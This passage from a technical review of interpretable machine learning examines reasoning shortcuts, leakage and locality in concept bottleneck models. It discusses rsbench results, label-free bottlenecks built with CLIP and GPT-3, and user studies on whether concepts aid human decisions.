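Such a layer can represent these rules, by the following unpublished argument. Suppose the layer receives a 1 for each of the six kinds of object listed above that is present and a 0 for each that is absent. Suppose also that each class has a weight of 1 for its own two kinds and 0 for the other four. If no scene satisfies two rules, the correct class has a logit of 2 and the others have at most 1.

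### Right classes, wrong objects

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (true rule given) | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.57 | – |
| CBNM | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| DPL\* | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.01 |

All three models classify almost every scene correctly but describe the objects badly. Bortolotti and colleagues report no SENN result for Clevr, where they included only a few representative models that fit the training data well. The CBNM's concept score is slightly below DeepProbLog's, but both vary by about 0.05 between runs, so giving DeepProbLog the rule made little difference.

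It is unclear whether the concept score refers to single properties or to complete objects. Random guessing would score about 0.36 on average across the four properties, so scores of 0.19 to 0.25 make more sense for complete objects.

Even DeepProbLog can get the objects wrong, because the only colours in the three rules are blue and yellow. An extractor can therefore report grey, red, green, brown, purple and cyan as a single colour without affecting any label. That alone reduces the 96 descriptions to 36, a collapse of 0.63 if the score counts complete descriptions. DeepProbLog's collapse was close to this, at 0.57. The CBNM used more of the available values than DeepProbLog, but its descriptions were no more accurate.

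The rule score of 0.01 is hard to interpret, though it looks like the worst result in the comparison. Bortolotti and colleagues could not test every combination, so they sampled 100 at random and fed them to the inference layer. Many of these were probably unlike anything in training. If each property is drawn independently and uniformly, the true rule assigns none of the three classes to about 92% of two-object scenes and 64% of four-object scenes. The paper does not explain how such scenes were handled.

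The score is also lower than random guessing would produce. Guessing would score about 0.33 if the three classes were equally common, and roughly 0.04 to 0.12 even if most of the sample belonged to a fourth class that the layer can't output. Something systematic must have lowered the score further, perhaps the alignment step, which has little useful information when the concepts are this poor. The result is fair evidence that nobody could read the correct rule off the aligned CBNM, but weak evidence about what the CBNM learned.

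Supervising the rule did not help much either. Training the layer on at most 500 sampled combinations did not help it generalize to others. Concept labels and contrastive learning gave much the same results on Clevr as on parity.

### A suite of tasks with known shortcuts

The Clevr scenes came from rsbench, a set of tasks, metrics and data generators that Bortolotti and colleagues published in 2024 to show how reasoning shortcuts affect different kinds of model. Its tasks fall into three groups. The arithmetic tasks use handwritten digits. In the logic tasks, a model decides whether a set of bits or shapes satisfies a formula, and in the driving tasks, it decides which actions are safe in a traffic scene.

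The 2024 experiments compare five models. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks start with the rule, while a CBNM learns it with a linear layer. The other two, an ordinary black-box network and a small network on top of CLIP's image features, have no concept layer. The team therefore looked for concepts in their activations with concept activation vectors, a method they admit is not always reliable.

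Bortolotti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a concept bottleneck model without concept labels would be equivalent to an ordinary network. They therefore gave the CBNM a few labels on most tasks, unlike in the 2025 comparison.

The metrics include the F1 and collapse scores used in the later comparison. On the driving tasks, collapse treats each combination of values for the 21 yes-or-no concepts as one value. The suite also produces confusion matrices, which show how often a model predicts each concept value when another is true. They show when a model confuses pedestrians with red lights, which an average score can hide.

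### Counting shortcuts before training

The suite includes countrss, which the team later extended to count joint shortcuts on the parity task. The program writes the conditions for a map $\alpha$ to give the right labels as a logical formula. A model counter then counts the formula's solutions. The total includes the correct map, so a total above 1 means the task has shortcuts.

The published examples with three bits are small enough to check by hand. The learned bits can be in any of six orders, and each can copy its true bit, reverse it, always be 0 or always be 1. That gives $6 \times 4^3 = 384$ maps. Suppose the rule is that all three bits must be 1 and the training data consist of one positive example. Each learned bit must then be 1 for that example. Two of the four options allow this, so $6 \times 2^3 = 48$ maps remain. If the one example is negative instead, the other 336 maps remain.

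More data removes many shortcuts, and with all eight combinations in the training data, only the six orders remain. If the label is instead the parity of the three bits, 24 maps remain even with complete data. Reversing any two of the bits doesn't change the parity, so there are four ways to read the bits for each order. All these figures match the program's output.

### Results on the logic tasks

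In MNLogic, the model takes images of zeros and ones and predicts whether the digits satisfy a formula. The team used the parity of four bits as the formula and gave the CBNM no concept labels. The CBNM scored 0.89 on labels and 0.48 on concepts, with a collapse of 0.01. The team counts this as a failure to learn the intended concepts, since the model identified only about half of the bits correctly.

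That conclusion is probably too harsh for the CBNM. The score appears to compare its values with the true bits without aligning them first, so an extractor would score lower even if it had only swapped the names of 0 and 1 in one position. The CBNM's low collapse and accurate labels suggest that it did tell zeros from ones. DeepProbLog's similar concept score of 0.47 is a real failure, because its fixed rule determines which value means 0 and which means 1.

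The CBNM's label accuracy of 95% is also surprising for a linear head, because a single linear layer that receives each bit separately can classify at most 11 of the 16 combinations correctly. The head in this experiment was therefore probably more powerful than a single linear layer.

Kand-Logic is harder. Each input consists of three pictures with three coloured shapes each, and the label indicates whether the pictures share a pattern, such as each containing exactly two shapes of the same colour. The rule applies to colours and shapes in the same way, so a model can confuse the two and still answer correctly. The CBNM had concept labels for 20 examples, covering red, squares and circles.

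| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| CBNM | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Black-box network | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| CLIP | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The CBNM predicts the concepts best but the labels by far the worst. If both answers are equally common, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.33, so the CBNM learned almost nothing about the label. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to the linear head, and they are right in this case, because deciding whether two shapes have the same colour is the parity problem again, with red and blue in place of odd and even.

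Its better concepts probably come from the 20 labelled examples, which no other model had. Guessing among three colours or three shapes would score about 0.33, so the black-box network and CLIP show no evidence of having learned the right concepts. The method used to look for those concepts may partly explain this result.

### Results on the driving task

BDD-OIA, one of the two driving tasks, consists of dashboard photographs labelled with 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as a red light, a person or a clear road. The model has to decide which of four actions are possible: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Researchers can't rearrange real traffic to create test cases, so Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a version with rendered street scenes and the same concepts and actions, and used it for their driving results.

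The CBNM had labels for nine of the concepts, including red lights and persons, on about 700 of the 6,820 training images. The last column of the table shows the label score under a changed rule for emergencies.

| Model | Labels | Concepts | Collapse | Labels, emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| CBNM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
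| Black-box network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The CBNM again learns the best concepts but predicts labels worst. Bortolotti and colleagues again blame the linear head, but this time the explanation is doubtful. According to the rules they list, a car must stop for a red light, a stop sign or an obstacle. A linear head can represent this with a weight of 2 for each and a constant of −1, which makes the score positive whenever at least one is present.

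Moving forward requires at least one of a green light, moving traffic ahead or a clear road, and no reason to stop. A linear head can express this rule with weights of 1 for each of the first three concepts, −4 for each reason to stop and a constant of −0.5. It can therefore handle at least these two actions, so the cause may lie in the training or in the concept values that the head received. Training the same head on the true concepts would show which.

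### When a pedestrian counts as a red light

In the driving example from Marconato and colleagues, the car still stops whenever it should if the extractor labels both red lights and pedestrians as red lights. The same is true if it labels both as pedestrians.

The two lead to different actions once the rule changes. In the rsbench scenario, the car is an ambulance that may cross a red light in an emergency but must still stop for people. The table shows what happens with the extractor that reports a red light both for red lights and for people.

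| In the street | Concepts reported | Ordinary rule | Correct in an emergency | Car's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Stop | Go |

In both emergency cases with a pedestrian, the car drives at the pedestrian. The opposite extractor makes the ambulance wait at red lights when nobody is in the road. This mistake is much less dangerous, but both extractors fit the training data equally well.

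The same thing can happen with a linear head. Suppose a CBNM computes the logit for "stop" as 6 for a red light, plus 6 for a pedestrian, minus 3. Either concept alone gives a 0.95 probability of stopping. To let the car pass red lights in emergencies, an engineer sets the red-light weight to zero. This edit is correct if the concepts mean what their names suggest. With the shortcut, however, a pedestrian activates only the red-light concept, so the logit is −3 and the probability of stopping falls to 0.05. The readable weights make the edit easy, but the engineer can't detect the shortcut from them.

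An average concept score might not reveal that an extractor misses a rare concept. The counts for BDD-OIA list 5,381 images with a red light and 163 with a person. If no image has both, an extractor that reports a red light and no person for all of them is right 97% of the time. The F1 score for "person" would be zero, but the average over 21 concepts would fall by only about 0.05. A developer who needs the car to recognise people has to check that concept separately.

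The emergency results in the previous table are weaker evidence of this danger than they appear. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks can swap one rule for another, so their losses of 0.18 and 0.10 plausibly reflect bad concepts. The CBNM and the black-box network learned the ordinary rule from examples, so part of their loss may come from applying that rule to a new situation. The averages also do not show how often a model failed to stop for a person.

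### Later work with the suite

The 2025 comparison is the main study to reuse rsbench with CBNM and SENN. Other recent work with the suite, such as Andolfi and Giunchiglia's work with prototypes, focuses on models that are given the rule in advance.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* searched eight of the suite's tasks for shortcuts and found them in all eight. Requiring the extractor to give different concepts different values removed every shortcut in two tasks. Even with this requirement, the artificial driving task had at least 10,000 shortcuts, the limit at which the search stopped.

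*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) objects that these counts assume one common set of values for all concepts. A scene with shapes, colours, materials and sizes has no such set, so someone must first translate its values into one, and the counts depend on the translation. The objection is serious for the exact figures but matters less for the pedestrian example, which needs no count.

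The theory behind the counts assumes that the concepts determine the label, which may not hold for real photographs. This is one reason countrss does not cover BDD-OIA. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) measures the mismatch on a version with six concepts and two labels, stop and go. The standard stop rule, applied to the annotated concepts, agrees with 97.1% of the released labels, so even a model with perfect concepts and the correct rule would appear wrong on about 3% of the images.

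The same paper gives its model prior knowledge about traffic, such as which concepts tend to occur together. Without concept labels, the best concept score was 0.498. Adding a few labels raised it much higher, which fits the paper's observation that a single stop-or-go label "barely constrains the six concepts".

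## Linear heads on concepts labelled by foundation models

Concept labels improved the concepts in most of the experiments above, but few datasets have them. Many recent bottleneck models therefore get concept names from a language model and concept scores from a vision-language model such as CLIP. They then add a linear head with few nonzero weights. Bottleneck models in general have become much more popular. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (2026) covers two papers on them from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

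### How a label-free bottleneck is built

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built the first bottleneck model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They started from a backbone, an existing image network that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, called the image's features.

For every class, they prompt GPT-3 for the features that identify it, the things that usually appear around it and the broader categories it belongs to. They then delete concepts with names longer than 30 characters, near-duplicates, concepts that CLIP doesn't match well with any training images, and concepts too similar to a class. Without that last filter, an explanation could simply restate the predicted class. The ImageNet model ends up with 4,505 concepts.

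CLIP scores every training image against every remaining name. A matrix $W_c$ turns the backbone's features into one activation per concept, $f_c(x) = W_c f(x)$, and training adjusts $W_c$ until each concept's activations follow CLIP's scores for its name. Let $q_j$ be the list of concept $j$'s activations on all training images and $P_j$ the list of CLIP's scores. After rescaling both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $\bar q_j$ and $\bar P_j$, the agreement is

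$$\text{sim}_j = \frac{\bar q_j^{\,3} \cdot \bar P_j^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q_j^{\,3} \rVert\, \lVert \bar P_j^{\,3} \rVert}$$

where the cubes apply to each entry. Cubing makes the images with the strongest scores count most, since a 3 becomes 27 while a 1 stays 1. If a concept's agreement is below 0.45 on validation images, the team drops it.

The last step keeps $W_c$ fixed and trains the linear head $W_F$ on the class labels. The training objective includes an elastic net penalty, which consists mostly of the sum of the weights' absolute values and pushes most weights to exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues set the penalty's strength so that each class has 25 to 35 nonzero weights.

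The table compares the result with the ordinary network and with an equally sparse layer placed directly on the backbone's unnamed features. Places365 is a collection of scene images, and CIFAR100 is a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes.

| Model | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | Birds | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
| Sparse layer, unnamed features | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
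| Label-free bottleneck | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by two to five percentage points. Oikarinen and colleagues still recommend using human concept labels when they are available and CLIP performs poorly, as it does on medical images. The knee X-rays would be such a case.

### A woodpecker and a hat

To explain a prediction, the team rescales each concept's activation to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data and multiplies it by the weight:

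$$\text{contribution of concept } j \text{ to label } y = W_{F}[y, j]\; \bar f_{c,j}(x)$$

For a photograph that the bird model correctly classifies as a red-headed woodpecker, the concept "a red head" makes the largest contribution. The explanation also lists "NOT a rosy breast" as a reason for the label, because the concept's negative weight and negative activation have a positive product.

The word "NOT" is a little misleading, because a negative activation only means that the concept scored below its average on the training images. Correcting activations by hand raises the same problem. In one ImageNet example, the model classified a strainer as a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, because "a hat" had an activation of 2.70. When the researchers set this activation to 0, the prediction changed to "strainer". But an activation of 0 means that "a hat" has its average score for ImageNet photographs,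 which doesn't mean that the image contains no hat.

The readable weights also allow permanent repairs. Oikarinen and colleagues looked for mistakes where the concepts seemed right but the weights seemed wrong, then moved some weight from the wrong class to the right one. Five such edits changed ten weights, corrected 38 predictions on the validation images and made 17 correct predictions wrong. Accuracy rose from 71.98% to 72.02%. They report only edits that improved the model, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, but few other image classifiers would allow such repairs by hand.

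### Testing the machine-made labels

All of this depends on whether the concept named "a red head" responds to red heads. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three datasets with human or otherwise known concept labels. It gives every model the dataset's own concepts rather than names invented by a language model, so that each concept has a true value for comparison.

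Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the label indicates whether the scene contains a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains celebrity portraits with 39 concepts, such as "bald" and "wearing lipstick", from which the models predict the person's recorded gender. The third dataset is the bird collection with 112 attributes.

The foundation models' labels varied a lot in quality. On the birds, the object detector Grounding DINO had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On Shapes3d, its precision was 0.18, and CLIP's precision and recall were both only about 0.3. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes look too different from the photographs these systems were trained on. They did not test larger vision-language models, which might label the images better, because of the computation required.

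They then trained five bottleneck models with linear heads. The first used the true concept labels, and the second used yes-or-no answers from the vision-language model LLaVA. The third, LaBo, applies its head directly to CLIP's scores, and the fourth, VLG-CBM, trains on Grounding DINO's detections. The fifth was the label-free model. The table gives F1 scores for the labels and a separate score for the concepts.

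| Model | Shapes3d labels | Shapes3d concepts | CelebA labels | CelebA concepts | Bird labels | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| LLaVA answers | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.79 |

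The label-free model predicts the labels about as well as the model with true concept labels on all three datasets, but its concepts are far worse. Machine-made labels led to fairly good concepts only for VLG-CBM on the birds.

Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher activation than a random image without it. Random guessing would score 0.5, yet ten of the twelve scores for machine-labelled models are lower, and the main text doesn't explain why. The scores would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where the score for guessing is roughly the concept's frequency. On Shapes3d, exactly five of the 42 concepts apply to each scene, so guessing would score about 0.12. The ranking of the models is probably sound under either reading.

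Another measure, disentanglement, supports this. Disentanglement ranges from 0 to 1 and is high if each learned concept helps to predict only one true concept. The models with true concept labels scored between 0.74 and 0.99. The others scored at most 0.39, except VLG-CBM, which scored 0.60 on the birds. Across 75 trained models, the correlation between the concept score and disentanglement was 0.86, whereas label accuracy is a poor guide to concept quality. The abstract nevertheless states that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

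### What a continuous activation can carry

A model can also misuse concepts that it predicts correctly. Suppose two bird species both have black wings, so "black wing" can't help to tell them apart. The extractor gives the concept a probability of 0.95 for species A, which usually sits in dark foliage, and 0.85 for species B, which usually appears against the sky. Both answers are correct. But a linear head with a weight of 100 and a constant of −90 turns them into logits for A of

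$$100 \times 0.95 - 90 = 5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 100 \times 0.85 - 90 = -5$$

and the sigmoid turns these into probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. The head classifies both species almost perfectly by a concept that they share. This is leakage, the same problem that let mixtures of 0 and 9 stand for other digits in the addition task.

Leakage differs from a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts or the rule is wrong even when the concept values are certain. Rounding the activations distinguishes the two in simple cases. The parity reader's values are already certain, so rounding changes nothing. In the bird example, rounding gives both species a 1, so the head always predicts "A". More accurate concept labels would not necessarily stop the leak. If the head receives logits, as in the models of Debole and colleagues, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 become 6.9 and 4.6, which a linear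 layer can easily separate.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the problem to the training objective. An ordinary bottleneck model has to predict the concept from its internal value, but it doesn't have to predict the value from the concept. The paper's Minimal CBMs add this requirement. Knowing only that a bird has black wings isn't enough to predict whether the value is 0.95 or 0.85, so the requirement pushes the values for black-winged birds together.

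Debole and colleagues measure leakage by comparing predicted concepts with true ones. They sort the $k$ concepts by their correlation with the label, weakest first. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's activations for the same concepts. The gap is the second classifier's F1 minus the first's, and the leakage score is

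$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max(\text{gap}_\ell, 0), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

where $Z$ sets the maximum to 1. In the example with the two species, the true value of "black wing" is useless and the activation is enough, so the gap is large.

| Model | Shapes3d | CelebA | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True concept labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
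| LLaVA answers | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

True concept labels did not prevent leakage. On CelebA, "big lips" and "bald" seem to leak the most in the model with true labels. The prompt may explain the 0.99 for LLaVA. It seems to have included a class name, and if this was the image's own class, LLaVA was given the label before it answered questions about the concepts.

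Low scores should be interpreted with care, because a model that predicts labels badly can hardly outperform the true concepts. This caution applies to VLG-CBM on Shapes3d and to every model on the birds, where the true attributes identify the species. An earlier preprint by Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), with the same title, attributed higher leakage to poor annotations, depending on the dataset. The journal version adds that the results show no direct correlation between annotation quality and leakage, which fits the table better.

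*Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025) limits leakage by keeping only a few concepts for each image, so the head has fewer activations to use. The prediction is linear in the remaining concepts, but the selection changes from image to image, which makes the rule less fixed than a CBNM's and closer to a SENN's.

### Looking at the right part of the image

A concept extractor can predict a concept correctly by relying on something else in the image. If apples in the training photographs usually lie in a bowl, the extractor can detect "red fruit" by the bowl. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) define a concept's local region as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine the concept. A model respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its prediction for the concept.

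They test this in three ways. The harshest test searches for the change outside the region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ that affects concept $j$ most:

$$\max_{x' \,=\, x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)} \big|\, g(x')_j - g(x)_j \,\big|$$

where $g$ is the concept extractor. The altered image may look like nothing in the data, and neural networks are generally sensitive to such attacks. Raman and colleagues report similar results when they limit the size of the change, up to a point.

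Their alternative is to search the dataset for another image with the same true value for the concept and the most different prediction. This avoids strange images, but it is a weak test of locality, since the region also differs between the two images. A single black wing that the extractor misses because of poor lighting would produce a large difference.

Masking is easier to interpret. It covers either the concept's own region or the region of an unrelated concept with a constant value. The score for "red fruit" should change when the apple is covered, but not when a separate bowl is.

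Raman and colleagues find that many models in practical use fail to respect locality, even on data without spurious correlations. They attribute this to extractors that can't always tell concepts apart. This failure can occur without leakage. A model that predicts "red fruit" from the bowl will be wrong when the bowl is empty, even if the bowl adds no information about the label beyond what the fruit provides.

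The bird data make this failure likely. The labels come from a majority vote within each species, so a sparrow photographed from behind may be labelled as having a striped breast even though the photo doesn't show it. The extractor then has to predict that label from some other part of the image.

### Whether two linear layers bypass the concepts

The label-free model has a further peculiarity, because both steps after the backbone are linear. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that they can be merged into one:

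$$W_F\,\big(W_c\, f(x)\big) = (W_F W_c)\, f(x) = W f(x)$$

The model is therefore an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's features. In experiments on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, linear bottleneck models reached more than 85% accuracy even when their concepts were meaningless strings such as "hboxpfschan" or terms from Roman law. Tapli and colleagues conclude that such models ignore their concepts.

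That doesn't follow from the equation alone, because the head's freedom depends on the number of concepts. The ResNet-50 backbone in this experiment has 2,048 features, fewer than the 2,500 random strings or the 4,751 relevant concepts. The bottleneck was therefore wider than its input and could pass on nearly everything. The same algebra applies to Koh and colleagues' bird model when its head receives logits, because the last step from features to logits is also linear. But that model has to distinguish 200 species using 112 numbers, which it learns from human labels.

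An explanation can still be correct when the equation holds. If $W_c$ really detected red heads, the woodpecker's label would still be a weighted sum of correct concepts, and the contributions would add up exactly. This is the argument for linear heads. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), for example, defines the CBNM by its linear layer and calls its predictions inherently explainable. But the results with random strings rule out using high accuracy as evidence that the concepts are relevant. This is true even when the layer is sparse, since the sparse layer on unnamed features reached 74.4% on ImageNet.

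Tapli and colleagues propose a non-linear layer as a remedy. In their abstract, they place it between the concepts and the classifier, but in their method they put it inside the concept extractor and leave the head linear. The extractor becomes two linear layers, $W_1$ and $W_2$, separated by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The dispute is therefore about the extractor, and a user still reads the head the same way.

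This change does not prevent the merging, as one line of unpublished algebra shows:

$$W_F\, W_2\, \text{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big) = W'\, \text{ReLU}\big(W_1 f(x)\big), \qquad W' = W_F W_2$$

The concept layer still lies between two linear steps, and the head can still merge with the linear step before it. The choice of concepts still matters, but now because the hidden units learn only what helps to predict the concept scores. Irrelevant concepts therefore probably lead them to discard information about the classes.

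When random strings replaced the relevant concepts, the non-linear model's accuracy on ImageNet100 fell by about 25 points, from about 85% to roughly 60%, whereas the linear model's hardly changed. But guessing would get only 1%, so a lot of information about the label evidently still reaches the non-linear head through meaningless concepts.

The remedy also lowers accuracy. With relevant concepts, the linear model reached 87.96% and the non-linear one 82.27%. Tapli and colleagues recover part of the loss by distillation, training the head to imitate a linear classifier that works directly on the backbone's features. This raises accuracy to 85.56%, but the classifier that the head learns to imitate never used the concepts. The researchers acknowledge that these models need further checks for leakage.

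They also propose testing a concept set before training. For each image, they apply softmax to the 100 highest concept scores and compute the entropy, which should be low for relevant concepts because a few of them match strongly. With the vision-language model SAIL, the entropy on ImageNet100 is 3.66 for the relevant concepts and 4.57 for the random strings, close to the maximum of 4.61. With CLIP, however, the entropy on the bird photographs is slightly lower for the terms from Roman law (4.42) than for the bird attributes (4.46). Their other suggestion, to train every bottleneck model a second time on irrelevant concepts and compare the accuracies, seems more dependable.

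### Whether the concepts help people decide

Oikarinen and colleagues report that label-free models were more interpretable than standard ones on two measures in a crowdsourced evaluation. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked whether such models lead to better decisions. They ran two studies with a total of 705 participants, after excluding 247 others who failed attention checks or kept leaving the browser tab.

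In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, with concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, 342 people assigned photographs to one of two sparrow species, with concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items without feedback. The model used six concepts and a linear head, and the researchers chose items so that the model classified eight of the ten correctly. One group worked without the model, one saw the model's label, one saw the label and the concepts, and one could change the concepts and watch the label update.

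| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people working alone. The evidence that concepts help more than the label alone is weaker, because the overall differences among the three groups with model support were not significant in either study. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label, which suggests that the concepts helped them notice the model's mistakes.

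About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, which is only just significantly better than with the label alone ($p = 0.049$). This may be because people who edit are more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole effect, since the same exclusion made no difference for the emails. But careful people may benefit from editing only when the concepts are easy to see, so the email result doesn't rule this explanation out.

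Participants edited mainly where the model was wrong. On the sparrows, they changed 33% of the incorrectly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. This left two thirds of the errors uncorrected, whereas the simulated radiologist corrects every finding. In both studies, people who edited concepts gave the model lower ratings than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen its mistakes.

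The sparrow study had favourable conditions, because its concepts came from human annotations and the researchers checked by hand that all six were visible in every photograph. A label-free model can use 25 to 35 concepts per class, with scores that nobody has checked, so its users would have more to inspect and less reason to trust it.
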